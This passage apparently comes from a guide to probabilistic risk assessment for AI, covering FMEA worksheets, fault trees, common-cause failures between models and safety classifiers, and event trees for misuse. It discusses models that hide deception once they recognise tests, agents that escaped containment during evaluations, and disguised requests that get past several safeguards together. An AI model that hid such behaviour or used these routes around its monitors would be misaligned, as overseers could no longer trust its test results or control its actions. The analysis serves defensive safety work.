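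"Deceptive alignment occurs" mostly restates the fear about the model as a whole. By contrast, a supervisor reading the row about the overworked reviewer could start looking for wrongly cleared accounts tomorrow, count them and reduce their number. It's also not clear that the training procedure failed in the deceptive alignment example. Its function is to make highly rated outputs more common, which it did, so if any part failed, it was the rating.

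An analyst could write a better row about the rating. The function would be "reviewers rate correct, honest answers above misleading ones", and the failure mode "a reviewer prefers a convincing wrong answer". The likely cause is a lack of time or expertise to check, and the effect is that training makes such answers more common. Specialists could rate a sample again and count the mistakes to give the occurrence score some basis. This row covers far less than the original, because nobody knows how much bad rating would produce deceptive alignment, or whether better rating would prevent it. But a developer can investigate and fix the failure it describes.

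Touzet and colleagues give only a one-line illustration in a table of many techniques. Engineers write FMEAs about functions as well as parts, so "the training fails to give the model the intended aims" could be a legitimate entry in a functional FMEA. Listing it would at least keep the team from forgetting the problem.

The scores are harder to defend. In the extended version of the example, Touzet and colleagues rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. They conclude that the resulting "extreme criticality score" justifies significant investment in further analysis and mitigation. But if the analyst translates those ratings into 10, 2 and 10, the RPN is only 200, which is lower than the 216 for a failure rated 6 in every column and the 240 for the disguised request in the invented worksheet. The case for investing in the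 problem rests on its severity and doesn't need an RPN. The detection rating also adds little, because it follows from the definition of deception and not from any test.

### Evident and hidden failures

Reliability engineers have a more useful way to think about detection, which is to separate evident failures from hidden ones. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* explains the distinction. It is by Rogero, a co-author of Wisakanto's who once assessed risks at ExxonMobil. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, becomes apparent during normal operation. A hidden failure does not, so a driver may discover that the spare is flat only when they need it. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can stick open without anyone noticing until they urgently have to close it. Hidden failures often affect equipment that matters only in an emergency, so they make other problems worse.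 Evident failures can also be dangerous, but operators notice them and can usually fix them.

Most of the failures that matter in the invented example are hidden. Customers complain within hours if the classifier blocks too many harmless questions, but nobody complains when it misses a dangerous exchange, because the user got the help they wanted. The developer therefore sees the same thing whether the classifier is missing attacks or there are none.

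Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing equipment on a schedule, for instance by lifting a relief valve by hand. A developer can do something similar by sending known dangerous exchanges through the live classifier every day and planting known cases in the reviewers' queue. Pan and colleagues list errors on such "sentinel" cases among the signs that a system's inputs have drifted from what it can handle. If planted cases reduced the detection score for the reviewers' mistakes from 9 to 4, that row's RPN would fall from 720 to 320. This improvement applies only to the kinds of cases the developer thought to plant, so failures on dangerous exchanges disguised in a new way would stay hidden.

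### Models that respond to testing

Scheduled tests are less reliable for a frontier model because it may recognise them. Rogero describes "honeypot" tests, which put a model in a simulated situation where it might benefit from deceiving its trainers. If the model deceives them, the trainers have learned something important. Training the model to pass the tests, as someone new to the field might do, also rewards it for getting better at cheating on them. Rogero concludes that this training can turn evident failures into hidden ones.

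Such a change could look like progress on a worksheet. Suppose deception in honeypot tests is initially scored 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 4 for detection, giving an RPN of 240. After the training, the model deceives far less often in these tests, so the analyst lowers occurrence to 2 and the RPN falls to 80. If the training mainly taught the model to conceal the behaviour, occurrence should have stayed at 6 and detection should have risen to 10, giving an RPN of 600. The test results would be the same whether the model had become less deceptive or better at hiding it. Tests that were not used in the training would help distinguish the two cases, but only if the model did not recognise those as tests too.

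There is some experimental evidence for Rogero's argument. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported experiments in which they trained models not to break rules covertly. The training greatly reduced this behaviour in their tests. It also made the models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour, so they could not rule out that it accounted for some of the improvement. An analyst therefore could not safely treat the lower rate in tests as the rate in ordinary use, though the results do not show that the training taught only concealment.

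Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that increasingly capable systems might make assessments less accurate, particularly when the systems act as agents. Tests can also understate a model's capabilities if, for example, they give it fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users will have. Either problem makes a detection score too optimistic.

Testing can also cause harm directly. Pan and colleagues note that in some cybersecurity evaluations where developers had reduced or switched off the ordinary safeguards, agents got past their containment or used an available network connection to affect real systems. The row for this failure in their FMEA lists unintended network routes among the causes, traffic across the boundary among the warning signs, and a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation among the controls. This row works much better than the one about deceptive alignment,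 because the function of a test enclosure is to contain the agent's actions, and an engineer can check that without knowing anything about the agent's aims.

The source of a detection score therefore matters as much as the number. A network log that the agent cannot alter is good evidence. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model might recognise the test, and very weak evidence if the developer also used the test for training. Pan and colleagues want every consequential action to pass through an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable, which would let the developer detect some failures without relying on behavioural tests. The analyst should also explain any score of 10. If nobody has looked for the failure, the obvious response is to test for it. If the model could conceal the failure from any available test, the developer would do better to restrict what the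 model can access.

### Safeguards, release procedures and the inside of a model

FMEA works best on safeguards and on a company's procedures for testing and releasing a model. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* warns that it cannot detect complex system-level ethical failures, and Koessler and Schuett raise similar doubts. These objections are a good reason not to write an FMEA worksheet for society, but they apply much less to a worksheet for a review queue.

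A release procedure is as easy to analyse as the queue. One of its functions might be "the committee approves only the version that the testers examined". The failure mode is that it approves a different version, perhaps because engineers altered the model after the tests to fix a customer's complaint. The safety results would then not apply to the model in use, so this mundane failure could undo months of testing. Software could compare the two version numbers automatically, which would make a good detection score easy to achieve. Pan and colleagues give a general rule that developers should document any change to a model, prompt or tool and retest whatever it affects.

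FMEA doesn't work inside the model, because the first column of the worksheet asks for each part's function and the model's layers have no assigned functions. The row about disguised requests avoids this problem by treating the whole model as a single part. The worksheet might also include a row about the model's aims as a reminder. An analyst who cannot defend a score for that row should leave the score blank and record the reason, since readers could not tell a guessed 2 from a 2 based on a thousand tests.

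## Building a fault tree

A fault tree can show combinations of failures that the FMEA worksheet had no place for, such as one disguise that defeats both the model and the classifier. The analyst works backwards from the top event, the undesired event at the head of the tree.

### From the top event to the basic causes

The top event needs precise wording. "The model helps a terrorist" leaves open how much help counts, and whether the tree must cover someone who steals a copy of the model. For the invented developer, a better version would be "In one attempt through the developer's own service, a determined user gets a complete answer to a dangerous biological request before a reviewer closes the account." The words "own service" exclude a stolen copy, which would need a separate tree. "One attempt" makes the probability a per-attempt figure, which matters because a chance of 1 in 1,000 per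 attempt is alarming if users make thousands of attempts a year. An event tree would cover what the user then does with the answer.

The analyst next identifies the immediate causes that would be sufficient to produce the top event. An analyst who jumps to a distant cause, such as "managers cut the safety budget", is likely to miss other routes to the same failure. Here the immediate causes are that the model answers, the classifier lets the exchange through, and account monitoring doesn't stop the user in time. All three have to happen, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate.

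The same question then applies to each of the three. An exchange gets past the classifier if the classifier misjudges it, or if the classifier is offline and the service keeps running without it. Monitoring fails if the software doesn't flag the account, or if a reviewer clears it or reaches it too late. Any one of these causes is enough to produce the failure it is listed under, so an OR gate joins the causes of each failure.

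A branch stops at a basic event, whose probability the analyst can estimate from evidence. The model's answer and the classifier's misjudgement are sensible places to stop, because the developer can measure how often each happens but cannot break a neural network down into parts that fail separately. The probabilities below are illustrative and keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 1 in 10.

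| Basic event | Letter | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers the request | A | 1 in 10 |
| The classifier misjudges the exchange | B | 1 in 11 |
| The classifier is offline and the service carries on | C | 1 in 100 |
| The monitoring software does not flag the account | D | 1 in 25 |
| A reviewer clears the account or reaches it too late | E | 1 in 16 |

In symbols, the top event is A AND (B OR C) AND (D OR E). If the events under a gate are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are:

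AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability at an OR gate is one minus the chance that none of its events happens. For the classifier this gives 1 − (10/11 × 99/100) = 0.1, and for monitoring 1 − (24/25 × 15/16) = 0.1. The AND gate at the top then gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 attempt in 1,000.

### Cut sets and importance

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The invented developer's tree has four: {A, B, D}, {A, B, E}, {A, C, D} and {A, C, E}. The set {A, B, C, D} would also cause the top event, but it is not minimal because either B or C alone is enough to make the classifier fail.

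The number of events in a cut set is the number of things that have to go wrong together. A set with one event is a single point of failure, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) says traditional safety engineers design systems to avoid. Touzet and colleagues recommend using minimal cut sets to decide which paths to quantify and mitigate first. In the invented example, the first would be {A, B, E}, in which the model answers, the classifier misjudges the exchange and the reviewer makes a mistake, because this combination accounts for more than half of the total probability.

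An importance measure ranks the basic events by their effect on the top event. One common version is the percentage by which the top event's probability would fall if a basic event never happened. Here, the probability would fall by 90% without the classifier's misjudgements, by 60% without the reviewers' mistakes, and by 9% if the classifier never went offline.

Another version measures how far the probability would rise if the basic event were certain. While the classifier is offline, the chance of a breach is ten times higher, at 1 in 100. So the developer would gain little from spending heavily to prevent rare outages, but should stop the service when one occurs.

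This ranking differs from the one in the FMEA worksheet, where the reviewer's mistake came first because nobody looks at the account afterwards. Under an AND gate, which safeguard acts last doesn't affect the total. Neither method includes cost, and hiring more reviewers may well be easier than building a better classifier.

### Failures with a common cause

These calculations assume that the safeguards fail independently. If they don't, the analyst has to multiply the chance that the model answers by the chance that the classifier fails *on the requests the model answers*, which may be much higher than its average failure rate.

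Engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a common cause that disables all the parts together, and that the remaining failures are independent. For n parts that each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a disguise that works on all three. The probability that all three fail is then 0.02 + 0.08³, or 0.0205. This is about 1 attempt in 49, some twenty times the figure for independent safeguards, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. In the tree, the common cause becomes a new basic event and a single point of failure, because it is enough by itself to produce the top event.

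| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All three safeguards fail | All four fail, if the developer adds another |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.0020 | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 0.0059 | 0.0051 |
| 20% | 0.0205 | 0.0200 |
| 100% | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |

Even a 1% share doubles the risk. At 20%, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind barely reduces the risk, although it would cut it tenfold if all four were independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the two extremes for ten layers of protection that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together 1 time in 10 billion if they are independent, and 1 time in 10 if they are perfectly correlated.

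*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point about pairs of barriers. When each barrier seldom fails independently, even a relatively small common-cause term can dominate the probability that both fail. The paper adds that independence is not enough if a barrier acts too late. This applies to a reviewer who closes an account after the user has the answer.

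The beta-factor model treats a common cause as disabling either every safeguard or none, so it can't represent a disguise that defeats the AI model and the classifier but not the reviewers. More detailed models can represent such cases but need more data. An analyst with little evidence may do better with the beta-factor model and a range of values for β.

### How often AI safeguards fail together

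AI developers have no established value for β, but there is good reason to expect it to be well above zero when one AI system checks another. McDermid and colleagues argue that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. They also warn that if a developer makes a safeguard by adapting the model underlying the system it protects, that model's weaknesses could affect both.

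The largest measurements come from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13% and 33% respectively.

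Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A developer that buys its classifier from a rival may therefore get less independence than it hopes for, because the best models on the market may also be the most alike in their mistakes.

These percentages describe what two models do once both have failed, so they are not values of β. A fault tree needs the chance that both fail. The percentages are more directly relevant when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct.

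Tieman and Markou (2026) come closer to what the tree requires. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they compared 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of test questions, including cases where only one model in a pair was wrong. Their score is 0 when two models give the same wrong answer no more often than chance, and 1 at the maximum possible agreement.

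To find out which pairs were safer, they also ran a file-compression program on the models' answers to 100 separate open-ended prompts, because texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 on the failure score, and those that wrote most differently averaged 0.086. Differences in the *meaning* of the answers barely changed the average, which went from 0.141 to 0.139. Choosing models that write differently might therefore roughly halve this kind of correlation, but not remove it. The result is only an association, and it comes from exam questions, not from attacks on safeguards.

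Polling several models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted.

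A developer that sends only low-confidence answers to a person may miss mistakes that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 questions and found that both gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence. The test was exploratory, and one of its comparisons rested on only 12 shared mistakes and was not statistically significant.

The most relevant evidence on a model and its classifier is in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), which found that both kinds of system treated explicit wording as a sign of harm. A blunt request therefore tends to trigger both safeguards, while a carefully worded one may get past both. The paper recommends that developers report how many dangerous requests a monitor catches among those the model would answer, which is the figure an analyst needs for an AND gate.

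A classifier's average miss rate can hide a large problem. Suppose the invented developer's classifier still misses 1 in 10 dangerous requests overall, but misses half of those the model answers. It would catch about 94% of the requests the model refuses, which keeps the average unchanged. If account monitoring stays independent, the chance of a breach is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, five times the original estimate. The one-half is illustrative. The paper's experiments mostly used a single target model and single-message requests in English, and its results for the most indirect wording rest on only 12 answered requests.

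Measuring dependence directly is hard when the safeguards are good. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined seven safeguards. Against a model with weak defences of its own, one safeguard blocked 96% of the attacks, leaving so few failures that its correlations with the others meant little. The other six could still be measured on a second, more resistant model, where 5% to 50% of attacks got past them. But repeated tests agreed only moderately, and such noise tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. The paper concludes that this kind of analysis is informative only where safeguards are weak.

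Testing would be feasible at the hypothetical developer's failure rates. A thousand attacks on the whole system should produce about one full breach if the safeguards fail independently, and about 20 if β is 0.2. The attacks would have to differ, since a thousand rewordings of one disguise amount to little more than one trial. If each safeguard failed only 1 time in 1,000, the same β would give about one full breach in 5,000 attacks, and the developer would need tens of thousands of attacks to estimate the rate.

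Some dependence between safeguards is visible without testing. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. They found that three of the techniques share almost all their weaknesses, including a model that pretends to be aligned: training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. An analyst should therefore not put these three under an AND gate and multiply their failure probabilities.

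Their assessment is a set of reasoned judgements, which they call exploratory, and it has minor flaws. In the table, they mark one technique, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

Given this evidence, independence is a poor default assumption for a model and a classifier that both rely on wording. Account monitoring is probably more independent of them because it relies on patterns of use over time, but that assumption needs to be tested by running the same attacks against all three.

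### Barrett and Baum's superintelligence tree

Common causes affect the probabilities in a tree, but the gates can be just as uncertain, as Barrett and Baum's 2016 tree shows. Its top event, a global catastrophe, occurs if a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity and then acts unsafely. Each of these two events requires three of the tree's six conditions.

Three of the six have further branches. Humans might build an AI that could improve itself into a superintelligence by inventing a new design, by copying a human brain in software or in some other way, and any one of these is enough. Copying a brain involves a chain of AND conditions, because somebody has to scan the brain, turn the scan into usable data and run the simulation.

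Another branch covers the failure of human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Barrett and Baum divide these attempts into mathematical proof before launch, training the AI as it improves itself, and any other approach. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can occur before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 30 basic events. But a single misunderstanding about how an AI's goals work could make all three approaches fail, so multiplying their failure probabilities would understate the risk.

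Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about which gate the containment branch uses, and the choice greatly affects the result. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if measures to contain the finished superintelligence fail, but in the next sentence they say both must fail. The second version must be right, because a superintelligence that people have successfully contained has not gained a decisive advantage. If each measure failed half the time, independently of the other, an OR gate would give a 75% chance of failure and an AND gate 25%.

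Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum deliberately leave a gate undecided and label it "AND/OR?". Developers might give an AI safe goals, goals that stay stable as it changes, openness to correction, or some other protection. They do not know whether one of these four would be enough or whether an AI would need all of them. If each fails half the time, independently, the overall chance of failure is 1 in 16 in the first case and 15 in 16 in the second. Barrett and Baum propose calculating the result both ways and assigning a probability to each version. The gap between the two results suggests that finding out which gate is correct would be worth more than refining the individual failure probabilities.

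Barrett and Baum meant the tree to help with communication and planning, and to be a foundation for later quantitative work. It can show which early events people should watch for and where they might intervene. Arrows link decisions, such as setting up boards to review risky research or paying for safety research, to the events they might affect. The tree serves these purposes reasonably well, but any total probability calculated from it would mostly reflect opinion, including opinion about the gates.

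### The election example

The fault tree in Touzet and colleagues has the top event "AI-enabled disinformation campaign successfully destabilizes a democratic election". They suggest four possible causes, given here in shortened form:

- F: AI generates highly convincing fake media.
- G: Human-led oversight fails to detect the fakes.
- H: AI-driven targeting delivers the disinformation to persuadable voters.
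- I: The platform's recommendation algorithms amplify it.

The formula "F AND G OR H OR I" has no brackets, so a reader has to guess how the causes are grouped. By the usual convention in logic, AND is applied before OR, which gives (F AND G) OR H OR I. The minimal cut sets are then {F, G}, {H} and {I}. On this reading, targeted delivery would destabilise the election by itself, even if nobody had made any fakes to deliver.

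A second reading is F AND (G OR H OR I), which has the cut sets {F, G}, {F, H} and {F, I}. Every cut set includes F, so preventing the fakes would block every path to the top event. On the first reading, preventing them would leave two of the three paths open. If the causes were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, the top event would have a probability of about 0.198 on the first reading and 0.027 on the second.

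Neither reading is very convincing. A campaign would presumably need convincing fakes that escape detection *and* some way of reaching voters, which is F AND G AND (H OR I). That version changes one of the original ORs to an AND and gives about 0.002, roughly a hundredth of the first figure. It still has no event for voters believing the fakes or changing what they do. The top event is also vague, because the analysts have not said what counts as a destabilised election.

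The example only briefly illustrates the technique, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished analysis. But these mistakes are easy to make, and easy to miss when the tree is described in a single sentence. Drawing the gates and listing the cut sets takes a few minutes, and if a cut set could not cause the top event, something in the tree is wrong.

### Objections to fault trees

Koessler and Schuett object that trees reduce a catastrophe to yes-or-no events. The objection has some force even for the invented developer, since a user might get only part of a dangerous answer. The analyst can set a threshold or draw separate trees for partial and complete answers. Either approach works well enough where specialists can agree on what a complete answer would contain, but works badly for the election, where any threshold would be close to arbitrary.

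An ordinary fault tree also ignores the order of events. At the invented developer, a reviewer who closes an account prevents the breach only if they close it before the user gets an answer. Dynamic fault trees add gates for events that matter only if they happen in a particular sequence, and for back-ups that take over when the main part fails. The calculation is harder because the analyst has to follow the system through its possible states over time.

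Feedback loops are a more serious problem. If missed accounts encourage more attackers to try the service, the queue grows, reviewers hurry, and they miss more accounts. This loop is hard to model even with a dynamic tree, and simulating the queue would probably serve the developer better. Fault trees of any kind also help little with accidents in which every part works as its designers intended.

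The list of causes will never be complete, especially if an AI system finds new ways to fail, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn. Barrett and Baum's "other" branches partly address this, much like Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for unforeseen scenarios, but any probability given to these branches is a guess.

Adding a forgotten cause under an OR gate can raise the top event's probability but never lower it, so the calculated probability is a minimum if the rest of the tree is right. An incomplete tree can therefore give a developer good grounds for delaying a release, but a low probability is much weaker evidence that the release is safe.

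The objection most specific to misuse is that attackers look for the easiest way in rather than choosing routes at random. Security engineers use attack trees for this. The gates are the same as in a fault tree, but the top event is the attacker's goal, and each basic event is labelled with the money, time or skill it requires. At an AND gate the analyst adds these requirements, since the attacker has to meet all of them. At an OR gate the analyst takes the lowest.

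Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to develop a disguise that works on both the model and the classifier, and another 10 to set up enough accounts to outlast the reviewers, for a total of 50 hours. Suppose also that the developer exempts a few trusted laboratories from screening and monitoring, that the attacker could trick one of them into giving up a login in 20 hours, and that the model gives this account the answer. The fastest attack then takes 20 hours. Doubling the time needed to develop the disguise would not change that figure, so the developer should deal with the exempt accounts first. These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but the comparison can be useful even with rough estimates.

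Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. With a common cause, the probability rises to 0.0205 and the attacker needs only 34. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. After the first success, the analyst should recalculate the tree with the disguise as a known event.

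## Following an event tree to harm

The invented developer's fault tree ends when a user gets a dangerous answer, and it gives a probability per attempt. To estimate harm, an analyst also needs to know how many attempts people make in a year and what they do with the answers, both of which an event tree can include.

### Drawing the tree

The analyst first chooses the initiating event and estimates how often it happens each year. For the invented developer, it could be "a determined user makes a serious attempt to get a complete answer to a dangerous biological request", with an illustrative frequency of 100 a year. The definition has to match the one used to measure the safeguards' failure rates. If the tests used carefully disguised requests, an analyst who also counted every blunt question as an attempt would predict far too many breaches.

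This mistake is easy to make with real data. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) needed to know how often criminals attempt ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's files and demand payment. One of their sources counted 493 million attempts in 2022. Given their estimate of the number of attackers, each attacker would have made about 160,000 attempts that year and succeeded in only a handful. They suspected that such sources count every scam email or automated scan, so they counted an attempt only when somebody tried to break into a particular system.

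Next, the analyst lists the safeguards in the order they act: refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring. Three safeguards that can each work or fail would give eight paths, but only four are needed because a path ends once a safeguard works. The analyst finds the frequency of each path by multiplying the initiating frequency by the probabilities along it. If the safeguards fail independently, the path to a breach has a frequency of 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year, or one breach every ten years.

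Each branch needs a probability that is conditional on the branches before it. For the classifier, this is the chance that it misses a request *that the model has answered*, which may differ a lot from its miss rate on all dangerous requests. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the failures of the three safeguards, and the vertical bar means "given that", then:

breaches per year = attempts per year × P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁ and F₂)

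The fault tree gave a much higher risk when a common cause accounted for a fifth of each safeguard's failures. On the same assumption, the event tree's three conditional probabilities are about 0.1, 0.26 and 0.78, and the developer should expect about two breaches a year.

| How the attempt ends | Times a year, independent failures | Times a year, shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | 90 | 90 |
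| The model answers, but the classifier blocks the exchange | 9 | 7.36 |
| Both fail, but monitoring stops the user in time | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| All three fail | 0.1 | 2.05 |

Monitoring fails only 1 time in 10 overall, but its conditional probability of failure on this branch is 0.78, because about three quarters of the attempts that get past the model and the classifier use a disguise that works on all three safeguards. To get the right number for this branch, the developer should test monitoring on accounts whose requests have already got past the other two.

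The developer would also struggle to spot the difference in its own records. Refusals are the same in both columns and the classifier's blocks fall only slightly, while breaches increase twentyfold.

The result is a frequency, so it can be greater than one. If breaches happen independently, 2.05 a year gives an 87% chance of at least one in a given year, compared with about 10% when the safeguards fail independently.

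### From a breach to its consequences

The analyst adds branches for what users do with a dangerous answer, since getting the answer does not injure anyone. Suppose 1 in 50 users who get the answer try to use it, and 1 in 20 of those hurt somebody. These figures are invented, as are the ones for injuries below. With 2.05 breaches a year, there would be about 0.002 successful attacks a year, or about one every 500 years.

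The analyst then attaches a harm to each end of the tree. If nine in ten attacks injure 10 people each and one in ten injures 10,000, the smaller kind of attack happens about once in 540 years and the larger about once in 4,900. The average is about two injuries a year, although no single year would have two injuries. The two kinds of attack would have separate rows in Kaplan and Garrick's table.

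The probabilities on later branches also depend on what happened earlier. Someone who has worked to get past three safeguards is probably more likely to act on the answer than an ordinary user, so a survey of all users would give too low a figure. Some of these people would have found help elsewhere, so the analyst has to subtract the attacks that would have happened without the model.

### Users who try again

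The 100 attempts so far came from 100 users who each tried once. In practice, a user who is refused can try again, and how retries affect the total depends on what changes between tries.

Suppose each user makes up to ten tries and stops after a success. If every try has the same 2.05% chance whatever happened before, the chance that a user eventually succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0205)¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

The 100 users would then cause about 19 breaches a year. If they learn from refusals, and each failure makes the next try a fifth more likely to succeed, the tenth try has about an 11% chance of success and the total rises to 42 breaches a year.

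Users gain very little by repeating the same disguise. If it can get past all three safeguards, it does so on the first try. Otherwise, a later try succeeds only if all three happen to fail for separate reasons. Ten tries with the same disguise would cause about 2.5 breaches a year, hardly more than one try would.

The total therefore ranges from 2.5 to 42 with the same safeguards and number of users. A developer could narrow this range by asking its testers to keep trying after a refusal and recording how often they succeed on the second, fifth and tenth tries. Tests of separate single attempts cannot provide this information.

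Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the user. Suppose the developer, in addition to its ordinary monitoring, closes half of the remaining accounts after each failed attempt, and the users cannot open new ones. Even users who learn would then cause about 5 breaches a year instead of 42. Most of this benefit would disappear if users could easily return under another name.

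The analyst can include all this by changing the initiating event to "a determined user starts trying" and adding a branch after each failure for whether the account stays open. The tree soon becomes too large to draw, but a short program can do the calculation.

### SaferAI's ransomware scenario

SaferAI has published a more developed version of this kind of calculation, in two papers led by Malcolm Murray. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and the ransomware estimates come from the companion report on cyberattacks. For a misuse scenario, they multiply four factors:

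expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The first two factors together give the frequency of the initiating event. Separating them makes sense because AI could affect one by attracting people who previously lacked the skill and the other by letting existing attackers work faster. The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities that each step of the attack succeeds, given that the previous step succeeded.

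Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The categories in the methodology paper would allow 560 combinations, but the cyber report covers nine scenarios, chosen largely because they are realistic, have been common in the past and are likely to get worse with AI. The analysts first estimate the risk without AI, then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They can therefore apply the same scenario to a later model by looking at its test scores.

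One of the nine scenarios has criminal groups of about ten people attacking firms with 75 to 250 employees. The groups steal data as well as encrypting it, so they can also threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues give these estimates for a world without AI, where the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

| Factor or step | Most likely value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1–40 |
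| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Break into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run their own software there | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |
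| Receive a ransom | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives a success rate of about 1.9% per attempt, or 38 ransoms a year across all ten groups. This is only a rough check, because the product of the most likely values is not the average outcome. The result ranges from one ransom every 80 years with all the lowest values to more than 4,000 a year with all the highest.

The true uncertainty is smaller than that if the errors in different factors partly cancel out. Errors made by the same person may not, since an expert who overrates criminals at one step may overrate them at every step. Murray and colleagues allow for this in their Monte Carlo simulation by taking all the values in each run from a single expert.

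Some of the inputs are less independent than they look. The analysts had three estimates of the number of attempts. One, 150, came from how much work a group could do. The other two, 350 and 400, came from how many successes groups achieve or would need to stay motivated. Both higher estimates are based on a technical success rate of about 10%, before considering payment, whereas the steps in the table multiply to about 6%. The analysts settled on 200 and gave most weight to the workload estimate, so the inconsistency probably matters little here. But anyone who revises the success rate should also revisit the number of attempts.

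Small errors compound over a long chain of steps. If an analyst overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10%, the product is 2.6 times too high. Something similar may explain an odd result in the cyber report, where the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven scenarios but reduced it in two. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for those two, with the rationale that AI tools might hinder a skilled attacker. Small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large reduction, and the simulated experts' overly narrow ranges lowered the average further. Murray and colleagues describe all their results as illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

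### What the four factors leave out

SaferAI's chain of steps is a single path through an event tree, so the whole attack counts as a failure if any step fails. But criminals who steal data can still demand money even if they fail to encrypt the victim's files, and the cyber report notes at least one well-known group now often relies on stolen data alone. An ordinary event tree would have a separate endpoint for this outcome, with its own estimate of the damage.

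Conditional probabilities account for dependence between the steps, but not between the four factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals would probably join in if attacks became more likely to succeed. If AI doubled the success rate, and the better odds then doubled the number of attackers, the damage would rise fourfold. An analyst who estimated the two factors separately could easily miss the second doubling.

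The simulation is also weak on extreme losses. It produces a range for the *average* yearly damage, so a result such as "we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion" is little help in estimating the damage in an unusually bad year. The methodology paper recommends modelling rare, extreme losses separately.

Murray and colleagues also leave out the AI's own safeguards. They assume that attackers have full access to its dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers could usually get past the safeguards of the time. They suggest adding the chance of getting access as a factor when safeguards improve. An event tree like the invented developer's could supply this number, but the analyst should apply it to each criminal group rather than to each attack. A group that spends a week finding a disguise that works can then use the AI for the rest of the year. Applying the 2%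 chance that a single try succeeds to every attack would therefore make the safeguards look far more effective than they are.

### The PRA for AI framework

SaferAI's analysts choose a few scenarios and study them closely. Wisakanto and colleagues are more concerned about scenarios that assessors overlook. They criticise assessments that cover only commonly cited hazards, and they designed their framework, PRA for AI, to make assessors search more widely.

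The assessor sorts possible hazards by aspects of the system, such as its knowledge, and by the areas of society the system might harm. They then trace pathways from an aspect of the system to the harms it could cause, and from a harm back to the aspects that could contribute. The assessor combines theory with test results and records the assumptions behind each estimate. For example, to assess whether an AI system might gain access to confidential information, the assessor can use theory to identify possible ways in and tests to find out which ones work.

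For the likelihood, the framework suggests a shorter chain than SaferAI's, which Murray and colleagues quote as follows:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

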